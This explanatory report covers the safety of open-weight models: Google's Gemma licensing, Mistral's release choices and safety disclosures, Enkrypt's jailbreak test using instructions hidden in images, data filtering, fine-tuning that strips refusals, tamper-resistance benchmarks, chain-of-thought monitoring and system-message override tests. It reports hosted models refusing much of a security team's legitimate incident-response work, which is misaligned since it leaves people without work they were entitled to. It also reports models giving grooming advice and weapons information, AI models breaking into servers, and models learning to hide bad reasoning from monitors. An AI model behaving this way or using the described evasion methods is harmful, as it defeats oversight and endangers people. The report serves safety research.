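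### From the Gemma terms to Apache 2.0

Before Gemma 4, Google published Gemma under its own Gemma Terms of Use, which prohibited uses including fraud, phishing and malware. Anyone who passed on the model or a modified version had to bind the next recipient to the same restrictions. Google could end the agreement with someone who broke the terms, and that person then had to stop using the model and delete their copies.

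Gemma 4 has the Apache 2.0 licence instead, which does not restrict what people use the model for. Phishing with Gemma 4 is still a crime, but it no longer breaches Google's licence. Google also gave up its contractual right to demand that people who misuse the model delete it, and distributors no longer have to pass on Google's rules. Google keeps its rights in the Gemma name, which the Apache licence does not grant, and can still set terms for customers who run Gemma on its cloud.

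The old terms would have done little to stop an anonymous criminal. Google would have had to discover the misuse, identify the person and take them to court. Someone planning a serious crime is also unlikely to worry about a licence. The terms probably had more effect on established companies, which have lawyers and assets, and on websites that host modified models. A website might remove a Gemma version built for fraud if Google could point to a breach of its licence. With Gemma 4, Google would have to rely on the website's own rules or on the law.

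The terms also created a risk for legitimate users, since a company that built a product on Gemma could lose its right to use the model if Google accused it of a breach. That risk is awkward for the "sovereign organizations" Google now wants as customers. The new licence may also help Google in Europe, because the old restrictions would probably have ruled Gemma out of the EU's exemptions for open-source models.

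For Gemma 4, Google offers guidelines and a toolkit for responsible use, and encourages developers to add safeguards suited to their own products. OpenAI took a slightly different approach with gpt-oss, publishing a usage policy alongside the Apache licence.

### What Google can observe after a download

Google can realistically keep its commitment to monitor "downstream model usage" only for some copies of Gemma. If a customer runs Gemma on Google's cloud, Google has an account to investigate and, depending on the contract, may have technical records. It has neither for copies on other companies' servers or people's own computers.

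Google can count downloads of Gemma, but the count is a poor measure of use. Hugging Face's page for the pre-trained version of the largest Gemma 4 model showed 803,209 downloads in a month, which indicates wide interest. One company may download the file once and serve thousands of people, while an automated system may download it again every time it starts. People can also copy the file to each other without using Hugging Face. The count doesn't show what anyone asked the model to do.

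Google can also test whether the modified versions of Gemma that people post still refuse harmful requests, but it cannot test the kind it would most need to check, such as a version that a criminal group keeps private.

Google also mentions a way for users to report misuse. Reporting depends on someone noticing the harm and knowing which model produced it. The victim of a phishing email usually can't tell whether Gemma, gpt-oss or a person wrote it.

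A pattern of misuse in public reports could still lead Google to change or delay the next Gemma. But Google's framework treats monitoring after release as a way to update its risk assessments and safeguards, and Google would learn less about Gemma this way than about Gemini, and more slowly.

### The removal of Gemma from AI Studio

In late 2025, Google withdrew a hosted copy of Gemma after a public complaint from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. At a Senate hearing, she had questioned a Google representative about news articles Gemma had invented that linked her and Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, to false allegations of child abuse. According to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), she then found that Gemma also produced links to fake articles when someone asked about her directly.

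Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 31 October. Within hours, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out and building with AI models. In *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*, Whitwam (2025) called Google's explanation vague but thought the decision seemed connected to the letter. Google said it had not intended Gemma for factual questions from consumers, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

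Google removed only one way of reaching the model. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and copies that people had already downloaded could still invent the same allegations. The removal mostly affected people who wanted to try Gemma in a browser, which fits Google's explanation that consumers were using a developer tool in the wrong way. It would have done little to contain a dangerous capability, since a determined attacker would have used another copy.

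Blackburn was not satisfied either. On 21 November she sent Pichai a second letter, complaining that the company had failed to respond meaningfully.

Google could have corrected a fault like this in Gemini for every user at once, but the lasting fix for Gemma was to train a better model and hope that people switched. Google included examples in Gemma 4's training that encourage it to hedge or decline to answer when it might otherwise invent facts.

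## How Mistral decides which models to publish

Mistral publishes the weights of its largest general-purpose model but withholds those of a document reader. Unlike Google, it does not limit its open releases by size. The company does not appear to have published a rule for choosing which weights to release, so outsiders have to infer one from its licences, prices and the reasons it gives.

### Mistral's models by access

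Mistral calls many of its models open, but their terms differ a good deal. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article on a French AI review site, lists the licences in Mistral's catalogue on 9 October 2026. The downloadable models had three different licences, and Large 4 was listed only as "open". The table adds the licence Large 4 received later that month and models whose weights are not public.

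| Access | Models | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights, permissive licence | Large 3 (675 billion weights), Small 4, Ministral 3 (3, 8 and 14 billion) | Apache 2.0 |
| Public weights, restricted licence | Medium 3.5 (128 billion) | Modified MIT, with exceptions for companies with large revenue |
| Public weights, restricted licence | Large 4 (about a trillion) | Adapted MIT, free unless the user sells model hosting |
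| Public weights, restricted licence | Voxtral TTS (turns text into speech) | CC BY-NC 4.0, no commercial use |
| No public weights | Medium 3, Medium 3.1, OCR 4.1 | Paid product |
| Confidential weights | Models supplied to particular customers | Customer must protect the weights and report leaks |

Some customers receive weights that the public cannot download. Mistral's *Partner-served deployment terms* call these weights "highly confidential" and require the customer to guard them at least as strictly as its own comparable secrets. If the weights leak, the customer must tell Mistral immediately. Mistral may not see how such a customer uses the model, but it knows who the customer is and has a contract to enforce.

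Mistral uses the label "Premier" for commercial products, which can include models with downloadable weights. It gave the label to Large 2, its flagship from July 2024, whose weights anyone could download. Willison reports in *Mistral Large 2* that the licence allowed only research and non-commercial use, and that businesses had to pay for the API.

Le Recul found that Mistral's pricing page describes the Apache 2.0 licence as being for research and individual use, and states that "commercial deployments require a Mistral license". The Apache licence has no such limit, so a company that downloads Small 4 can sell a product built on it without asking Mistral.

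### Danger, size or revenue

A model's size predicts very little about whether Mistral will publish it or how strict its licence will be. Mistral has published both its largest and its smallest models, and Medium 3.5 has a stricter licence than Large 3, which is five times as big.

A model's danger is not a much better predictor of whether Mistral will publish it. Mistral published Large 4 even though it is probably the most useful model the company has made for breaking into computers. In its October announcement, Mistral reported that the preview version solved 93% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. CAISI gave gpt-oss-120b a score of 49.5 on the same set. The two tests may have used different settings, but the gap is large.

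Mistral gives Large 4's cyber ability as a reason for publishing it. It argues that hosted models refuse legitimate security work, and that losing access to a model during an attack is a security risk. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, describes a case that supports this. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to respond using two Anthropic models. Those models refused much of the work, and the team switched to an open model from Z.ai.

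The argument is good for defenders, but it applies just as well to attackers, who also want a model that does not refuse and that nobody can take away. Mistral has published little evidence on whether publishing Large 4 helped defenders more than attackers.

A model's risks may still affect which version people get, and when. Mistral first offered Large 4 through its API and held back the weights for about three weeks while it let security companies, vetted partners and state authorities test the model with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". The day after the weights came out, Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (2026) reported that Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, would get early access to a version of Large 4 specialised for penetration testing, vulnerability analysis and incident response.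 Caution would explain why Mistral gave this version to a security company first, but so would the fact that security companies pay well for such tools.

Revenue is the best predictor of the three, mainly because of whom the licences restrict. The Medium 3.5 licence restricts companies with large revenue, and the Large 4 licence restricts companies that sell hosting. Both let an anonymous hacker use the model for free. Licences written to reduce danger would do roughly the opposite, restricting the hacker more than the companies.

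The prices also fit this pattern. Mistral charges more per token for Medium 3.5, which has the stricter licence, than it did for Large 3, even though Medium 3.5 is much smaller. Medium 3.5 costs $1.50 per million tokens sent and $7.50 per million returned. Large 3 cost $0.50 and $1.50, according to Mistral's launch page.

Revenue can also explain why Mistral publishes any weights. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that "business continuity" is the top request from customers in regulated industries, and that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". These customers may pay Mistral for support and customisation, and might not have chosen a company that only sold access to its servers.

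A motive that explains both publishing and withholding is hard to disprove, so this explanation isn't settled. Large 3 is the hardest model to explain this way, because Mistral released its flagship of December 2025 under Apache 2.0 and let competitors sell it. Mistral gave an idealistic reason at the time, saying it wanted AI to rest on "transparency, accessibility, and collective progress". Ten months later it released the next flagship under a licence that protects its hosting business. It has also deprecated the hosted version of Large 3 in favour of Large 4.

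### From Medium 3 to Medium 3.5

The Medium line is a useful test because Mistral went from withholding the weights to publishing them within a year. Mistral's model register dates Medium 3 to 7 May 2025 and Medium 3.1 to 12 August 2025. Neither had public weights. Medium 3.5 followed on 29 April 2026, and anyone can download its 267 gigabytes of files from Hugging Face.

Mistral published Medium 3.5 even though the model was important to its own products. According to heise online's *Mistral AI*, it was to become the standard model in Le Chat, the company's chatbot. The Decoder reports that it also replaced Mistral's reasoning model in Le Chat and its coding model in a programming tool.

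Mistral released Medium 3.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, which normally lets anyone use, change and sell software with almost no conditions. Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, quotes the model card on Hugging Face as offering commercial and non-commercial use "with exceptions for companies with large revenue". In the card for its compressed copy of the model, NVIDIA (2026) tells people who want to deploy and customise the model to contact Mistral. Medium 3.5 is therefore an open-weight model, but like Large 4 it probably does not count as open-source under EU law.

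Publishing the weights moved much of the responsibility to deployers. A company that downloads Medium 3.5 has to add its own filters, and to do that well it needs to know which harmful requests the model refuses, how easily people can get around the refusals, and what the model could do if it didn't refuse.

Mistral does not appear to have published safety test results for Medium 3 or Medium 3.5. Its documentation page for Medium 3 covers speed, performance, context length and features. ConductAtlas's record of the Medium 3.5 card lists the licence, prices, context length and ways to connect to the API, with no safety test results among its key facts. ConductAtlas logged six changes to the card between July and September 2026. The ones it describes concern prices, navigation, the order of features and a list of related models.

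ConductAtlas' *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety* presents, as an excerpt from the Medium 3.5 card, the statement that "downstream deployers bear primary responsibility" for safety controls specific to their use. If genuine, the statement would settle who is responsible, but no page of Mistral's own seems to confirm it. ConductAtlas notes on the same page that the wording is "paraphrased rather than reproduced verbatim" and that it partly inferred the division of responsibility from what such cards usually contain. On a related record, it discloses that a model generated the description and no person read it. The statement is therefore not reliable enough to quote as Mistral's.

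Mistral warned in its October 2025 documentation that its open models were not tuned for safety. Mistral at least alerted deployers that they had safety work to do, but the warning included no results for them to start from.

### What Mistral has shown about Large 4's safety

Mistral seems to have published more about the safety of Large 4 than of Medium 3.5. When it released Large 4's weights, Mistral reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, averaged over the cyber-related prompts in three public test sets (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm).

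| Model | Harmful cyber requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview version | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 51% |

Mistral ran the test itself and chose which rival models to include, and its lead over Kimi K3 is small. The prompts are public, so any of these developers could have trained on similar ones. Still, a high refusal rate is a real change for a company that had described its open models as not tuned for safety. It should reduce casual misuse by people who run the model without modifying it.

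Like any refusal score, this one measures how often the model refuses requests, not whether it is able to fulfill them. Mistral does not appear to have published a malicious fine-tuning test of Large 4, or any results on biological or chemical weapons.

Mistral reports cyber ability as a selling point. Large 4 scored 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures how well models find, reproduce and fix security flaws in real software. Stock called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's own chart shows two Chinese open models scoring higher, MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57%.

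Ranking second or third would support a safety case for Large 4 better than ranking first. If attackers could already download two stronger models, releasing Large 4 probably added only modest risk. To show this, Mistral would have to compare the models on attacks as well as on defensive work, and it does not seem to have made the argument.

The three-week preview was a sensible precaution, since Mistral could still have cancelled the release if a tester had found a serious problem. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported at the start of the preview that Mistral planned to publish the weights on 27 October, and the company published them on the 29th. Such a short test with a planned end date leaves little time to act on a serious finding. Mistral does not appear to have published what the state authorities or security companies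 found.

Mistral also kept training the model while others were testing it. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, rose from 28% to 41% over the three weeks of testing. The released model is therefore clearly more capable than the one the testers first received. If they did most of their testing on the early version, some of the released model's abilities went untested. OpenAI had a milder form of this problem when it ran some of its gpt-oss tests on a near-final version of the model.

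### The missing safety framework

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral and 15 other companies promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was supposed to include thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. OpenAI and Google have published theirs, but Mistral does not appear to have done so as of December 2026.

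The biggest difference between Mistral and the other two companies is that Mistral has no public threshold that Large 4 could have crossed. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks leave them plenty of discretion, but an outsider can at least compare a release with what the company promised.

Mistral also has legal duties. It signed the EU's Code of Practice, but the Code's safety chapter covers only models that pose systemic risk. Mistral's register lists the Medium models and Large 3 simply as "General Purpose AI Model". If those classifications are right, EU law did not require Mistral to test Medium 3.5 for severe risks.

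Large 4 is less likely to have stayed below the legal threshold of 10^25 operations. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, and Franzen says the run took roughly two months. Each processor performs at most about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit format, so at full speed the run would have reached about 4.9 × 10^25. It would have passed the threshold at an average of just over a fifth of full speed, and large training runs usually average more than that.

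A second estimate starts from the model's design. Large 4 uses only about 49 billion of its weights for each token. At six operations per active weight per token, training would reach the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens, a large but not implausible amount for a flagship model. Neither estimate is precise, but together they make it likely that Large 4 is near or above the threshold.

If a model is above the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, Mistral must assess the model's severe risks and send a report to the Commission's AI Office. That report can stay confidential, so Mistral may have done much more testing than it has shown the public. In that case, the AI Office could judge whether the release was careful, but deployers, who have to build the safeguards, could not.

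### What Mistral discloses about training

Mistral publishes model weights but discloses almost nothing about what went into them. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 comparison of AI companies by Stanford University's research centre CRFM, graded what Mistral disclosed about Medium 3. Mistral scored zero on each of the first 26 indicators, which cover training data, the people who label it, computing and energy. The report quotes a Mistral help page that begins, "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

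Mistral disclosed no more about the training data for its open models than for Medium 3, which had no public weights at the time. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry confirms that the weights are available but finds no information on the data used for the original training or the fine-tuning. Without that information, a deployer cannot tell whether Mistral removed dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, before training.

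Disclosure has improved somewhat since then. Mistral named the processors it used for Large 4, whereas it received no credit on this point for Medium 3 because it had not disclosed them. It also publishes a summary of the training data for Ministral 3 3B, the smallest model in that family, as EU law requires. AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), an outside assessment, reports that Mistral last updated the summary on 31 July 2026. Mistral may have timed the update with enforcement in mind, since the Commission gained the power to fine companies two days later.

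### The Enkrypt test of 2025

The best-known outside test of Mistral's safety dates from May 2025 and covers models that are now old. Enkrypt AI, an American company that sells AI security and compliance services, tested Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12b, two models that read images as well as text. Davies reports in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* that Enkrypt sent the models 500 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.

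Enkrypt found that Pixtral-Large was 60 times as likely as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce material about child sexual exploitation. Pixtral-Large and a second Mistral model were also 18 to 40 times as likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both Mistral models complied when asked how to persuade a minor to meet for sex, and added that the information was meant for prevention. Enkrypt attributed the harmful answers to instructions hidden inside image files, which can get past filters that check only text.

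Ratios like these can mislead when the lower number is very small. A model that fails 60 times as often as its rival might fail on 60% of prompts against the rival's 1%, or on 6% against 0.1%. Enkrypt also profits when companies worry about unsafe models, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test. But the answers Davies quotes are bad regardless of how other models compare.

Enkrypt tested both models on other companies' servers, reaching Pixtral-Large through Amazon's cloud and Pixtral-12b through Mistral, so the test also did not compare open and hosted copies of the same model. Any filters those hosts applied did not stop the answers.

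Mistral replied that it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the results in detail. It also said it was partnering with Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children, on tests for such material. Thorn told Euronews that it was not then working with Mistral on testing, although the two were in discussions. Mistral had joined Thorn's wider child-safety commitments the year before.

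Mistral did better in another outside test, run by MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs standard tests of AI systems. MLCommons' *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402* gives a 2024 model an overall safety rating of "Very Good", the second-highest of five grades, based on its answers across many kinds of hazard. The two tests used different prompts and different models, so their results don't contradict each other, and they can't show whether Mistral's hosted models are safer than its open ones.

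More recent independent tests of Mistral's models, such as the Cyber Index, mostly measure capability. No outside group appears to have published a broad safety test of Medium 3.5 or Large 4, so the main public evidence that Large 4 refuses harmful requests is Mistral's own chart.

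## Safeguards trained into the weights

Everyone who downloads a model receives the safeguards trained into its weights, including people who intend to remove them. How long a safeguard lasts depends largely on whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has it but is trained to refuse to use it. Someone with the weights can remove refusals with a little training, but to add missing knowledge they have to find it elsewhere and train the model on it.

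### Filtering the training data

A model picks up most of its knowledge during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Before training begins, a developer can remove dangerous material, such as research on making viruses spread more easily, from the training text.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o, an earlier hosted model, to remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. It also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

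Wallace and colleagues checked the effect of halving gpt-oss's biology data by comparing the model with o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The two models score similarly on general science and mathematics tests, so if the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology. After the team trained o4-mini to stop refusing, so that refusals would not distort the comparison, the two models did about equally well on biology.

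This is fair evidence that halving a dataset achieves little, but much weaker evidence about filtering in general. Papers and textbooks repeat the same facts many times, so a model can learn them from the remaining half. OpenAI reported no comparison with a version of gpt-oss trained without the weapons filter, so nobody outside the company knows what that filter achieved. The two models probably also differ in ways other than their biology data. In at least one of OpenAI's biology tests, both models could browse the web and look up facts they had not learned.

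Wallace and colleagues also find it reassuring that halving the biology data made so little difference to gpt-oss, because an attacker who trains the model on more biology text may gain little too. That is plausible for text like the datasets OpenAI halved. But a serious attacker would look for the specialised material that the filter removed, and the comparison does not cover that material.

### The Deep Ignorance experiments

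In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a developer tries to remove a subject completely. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, and the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text.

One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a long list of words linked to dangerous biology, which came to about 8% of the pre-training documents. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. A milder one used a classifier in the last stage of training to put harmless documents back. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

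The filtered models did no worse than the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about biology that could matter for weapons, they scored at about chance when they could not see the possible answers, and somewhat better when they could.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights), or about 300 million tokens. Defences that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the best other defence in the study, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

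Ten thousand steps is still not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which someone could rent for roughly $100. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training data than computing power. The dataset they used for the attack covers only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, yet it and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. But that obstacle may shrink, since other researchers have made open models better at dangerous chemistry by training them on a hosted model's answers.

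### When the information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

This matters because attackers can connect an open model to a search tool, and web browsing was one of the main reasons gpt-oss improved in OpenAI's malicious biology tests. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little if a person could easily find the same information without it. But a novice may need help understanding a technical paper, and language models are good at explaining papers.

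The experiment does not show how much a filtered model could help. The team designed the questions so a non-expert could easily answer them from the abstract, so a good score shows only reading comprehension. A filtered model might still fail to plan a long experiment from several papers, because that requires background knowledge.

A method called circuit breaking partly addresses this weakness. It trains the model so that dangerous subjects disrupt its internal activity, making its answers on them useless even when the information is in the prompt. Adding it to a filtered model improved resistance to several attacks, but none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

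The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models wrong answers by training them on versions of the dangerous papers that a language model had rewritten with false information. This failed, and often made the models better at the biology questions, perhaps because even false biology taught them how to guess.

### What filtering can and cannot remove

Filtering seems to work for facts but not for general behaviour. A model can learn the details of a laboratory procedure only from the few documents that contain them, but it can learn to be insulting, or to go along with a harmful request, from almost anything people write. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why earlier attempts to filter out toxic text did not reliably make models safer. A developer could therefore use filtering against biological weapons, but should not expect it to prevent harassment or the kind of grooming advice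 that Enkrypt got from Mistral's models.

Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text, since a dangerous sentence can appear in an otherwise harmless article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They either let the model read a forbidden token without learning to predict it, or replaced the token with a blank. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of the closely related field of biology.

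They measured the effect by estimating how much computing it would take to train an unfiltered model that was equally bad at medicine. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, this was about a 7,000th of the computing used to train the filtered model when they blanked out tokens, and about a 30th when they removed whole documents. That filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model, which eases the worry that a model has to understand a danger to refuse it.

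Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew. This is encouraging, but the largest open models have hundreds of times as many weights as the largest one in the experiment, and a bigger model may infer some of the missing facts from the rest of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues' models are also text-only and not competitive with other open models of their size.

Filtering can remove useful knowledge, because a vaccine researcher may need the same facts as an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the host of a filtered model could give trusted users access to a database of the missing material. A developer cannot restore the knowledge this way for selected users of a model that anyone can download.

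Outsiders also have trouble judging companies' filters. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers that mentioned filtering, including OpenAI and Google, had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the results.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and cyberattack material

Cybersecurity is harder to filter than biology because attacking software takes much of the same skill as writing and repairing it. The Chinese developer Moonshot tried it in October 2026 with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack-related material from training so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do.

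Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, which allows a direct comparison. The scores come from Moonshot's own test of how well models exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Without the filtering, the new model would have improved on Kimi K3 by 57 percentage points, and the released version kept about five-sixths of that gain. Much of the gain probably came from general improvement at programming, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. The released model scored 65.7% on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

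The cut reduced marginal risk more than it first appears, because the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test and the released version did not. In absolute terms, the released model is still a capable hacking tool, because it solves 81% of such tasks.

Moonshot's scores are for the model as released, and they do not show how much of the lost 9.5 points attackers could recover by fine-tuning it. Much writing about hacking is public, so attackers could train the model on material like what Moonshot removed. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so if it filtered only the new training data, K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had already learned about attacks.

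### Refusal training in an open model

Before anyone modifies it, gpt-oss refuses about as well as o4-mini, a comparable hosted model. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b with known jailbreaks in four areas, including violence and non-violent crime. It responded safely 98% to 99% of the time, within two percentage points of o4-mini in every area. Both models failed more often in harder conversations based on how people use ChatGPT. On non-violent crime, gpt-oss-120b responded safely 69% of the time and o4-mini 66%.

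A hosted model's better protection against misuse therefore does not come from better refusals.

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request and leaves most of its knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. Further training can remove the wrapper without damaging those abilities, as OpenAI confirmed when it reduced gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero.

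Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Even a careful company that trains Gemma on its customer-service records could therefore weaken the model's refusals without noticing, so it should repeat its safety tests afterwards.

Some open models need little tampering before they comply with harmful requests. When CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Hossain and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. An early Mistral model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 0.64 before any tampering and 0.90 after. Mistral's recent refusal scores for Large 4 are a clear improvement on the early model.

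### Training models to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. One approach, TAR, simulates an attacker during training. It repeatedly fine-tunes the model to be harmful, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack works less well. Other approaches, including circuit breaking, try to disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful requests.

Researchers have often claimed that these safeguards withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but when others attacked them, the best lasted only several hundred steps. One reason for the gap is that each team chose its own attacks and measure of success. TamperBench is an attempt to create a common test.

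Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on 21 models, five of which had built-in defences. They tried up to 40 settings for each attack, as a persistent attacker would, and counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. The last condition matters because a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason well is of little use to a criminal.

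Every model had at least one serious weakness, with the worst attack on each raising its score above 0.74 on the scale from 0 to 1. The five defended models were all versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, which reached 0.88 without a defence. TAR lowered this by 0.12, the largest improvement, but the TAR model's score on the knowledge test fell from about 45% to 18% even before any attack. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answering in the wrong format.

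The team also applied seven defences to three models. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of them left the Llama models almost unable to answer the knowledge questions, but attackers could still make those models comply.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack that used less training and mostly harmless data. After the team tuned a defence called Booster for one model, the attack produced a harm score of 0.07, compared with 0.56 without the defence. Booster could therefore help against accidents, such as a few bad examples in a deployer's dataset, but it made almost no difference against a determined attacker.

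Most of these models have 8 billion weights or fewer, but larger models do not seem to resist tampering better. In early tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as smaller models from the same families. Hossain and colleagues did not test models trained on filtered data, so their results do not contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues.

As of 2026, no published method reliably protects refusals in a downloadable model from tampering. Filtering the training data lasts longer, but it only limits what the model knows. OpenAI's account of gpt-oss describes data filtering and refusal training but mentions no training against tampering. That omission is hard to criticise, given how poorly such training has performed.

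### Reasoning that deployers can monitor

A developer can also design an open model to be easier for honest deployers to control. For example, gpt-oss writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Deployers can read this text, or have another program check it, for signs that the model is planning to cheat or to help with something harmful.

OpenAI had found in earlier research that penalising a model for bad thoughts can teach it to hide them while still misbehaving. OpenAI therefore avoided direct training pressure on gpt-oss's reasoning, to give deployers a better chance of building their own monitors.

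The drawback is that gpt-oss's reasoning can contain false statements and language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies, so OpenAI tells deployers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users. Deployers can also easily lose the benefit, because penalising what the model writes in its reasoning during fine-tuning could produce the concealment that OpenAI tried to avoid.

### Obedience to system messages

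Deployers often control a model through written instructions. A company that hosts gpt-oss can set rules in the system message, and a firm that builds a product on the host's servers can add its own in a developer message. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow the system message over the developer message, and the developer message over the user's, when they conflict. It tested this by having users try to override the rules.

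| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the system message secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Resists a user's attempt to override the system message | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
| Avoids a phrase that the system message forbids | 91.2% | 79.3% | 93.7% |
| Protects a password in the system message | 96.5% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| Avoids a phrase that the developer message forbids | 90.9% | 66.1% | 91.2% |
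| Protects a password in the developer message | 100% | 94.6% | 94.7% |

The larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o4-mini on some of these tests and beat it on one. But it revealed its system message in about 17% of attempts, compared with less than 1% for o4-mini. OpenAI does not know why the gpt-oss models are weaker here.

A deployer may try to block a new jailbreak by adding a line to the system message, but OpenAI warns that this may work less well with gpt-oss than with o4-mini. This matters because the people who deploy gpt-oss have the most need to write their own rules. OpenAI notes that they can fine-tune the model to resist the jailbreaks they encounter, but this takes more skill than editing a message. In any case, deployers should not keep passwords or other secrets in a system message.

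### Separate safety classifiers

All three companies also publish classifiers that deployers can run beside a model. Unlike refusal training, a classifier is a separate download, so an attacker who runs gpt-oss on their own computer can leave it out. Classifiers are useful to deployers who want filters like those on a hosted model but have no safety team to build them.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the deployer's written policy and a piece of text, reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, and returns a label. A gaming forum and a children's charity can therefore use the same model with different rules and change those rules without retraining it.

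OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares gpt-oss-safeguard with Safety Reasoner, a similar internal tool. In the hardest test, a model had to apply several policies to each text and got credit only if it judged every policy correctly. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, Safety Reasoner 52.2%, and ordinary gpt-oss-120b 32.5%. On two easier public tests, the open and internal tools scored within about two points of each other. Deployers therefore get a tool that performs close to OpenAI's own, though both can be unreliable when applying several policies at once.

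The larger practical problem is that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and needs a lot of computing, which makes it hard to run on everything a large service handles. For its internal Safety Reasoner, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content to examine, and sometimes lets the check finish after the user has the answer. A deployer would have to build a similar arrangement. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks.

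Google's equivalent is ShieldGemma, a family of classifiers built on earlier Gemma models. The text classifiers check for a few kinds of harm, such as harassment and dangerous content, and a later one checks images.

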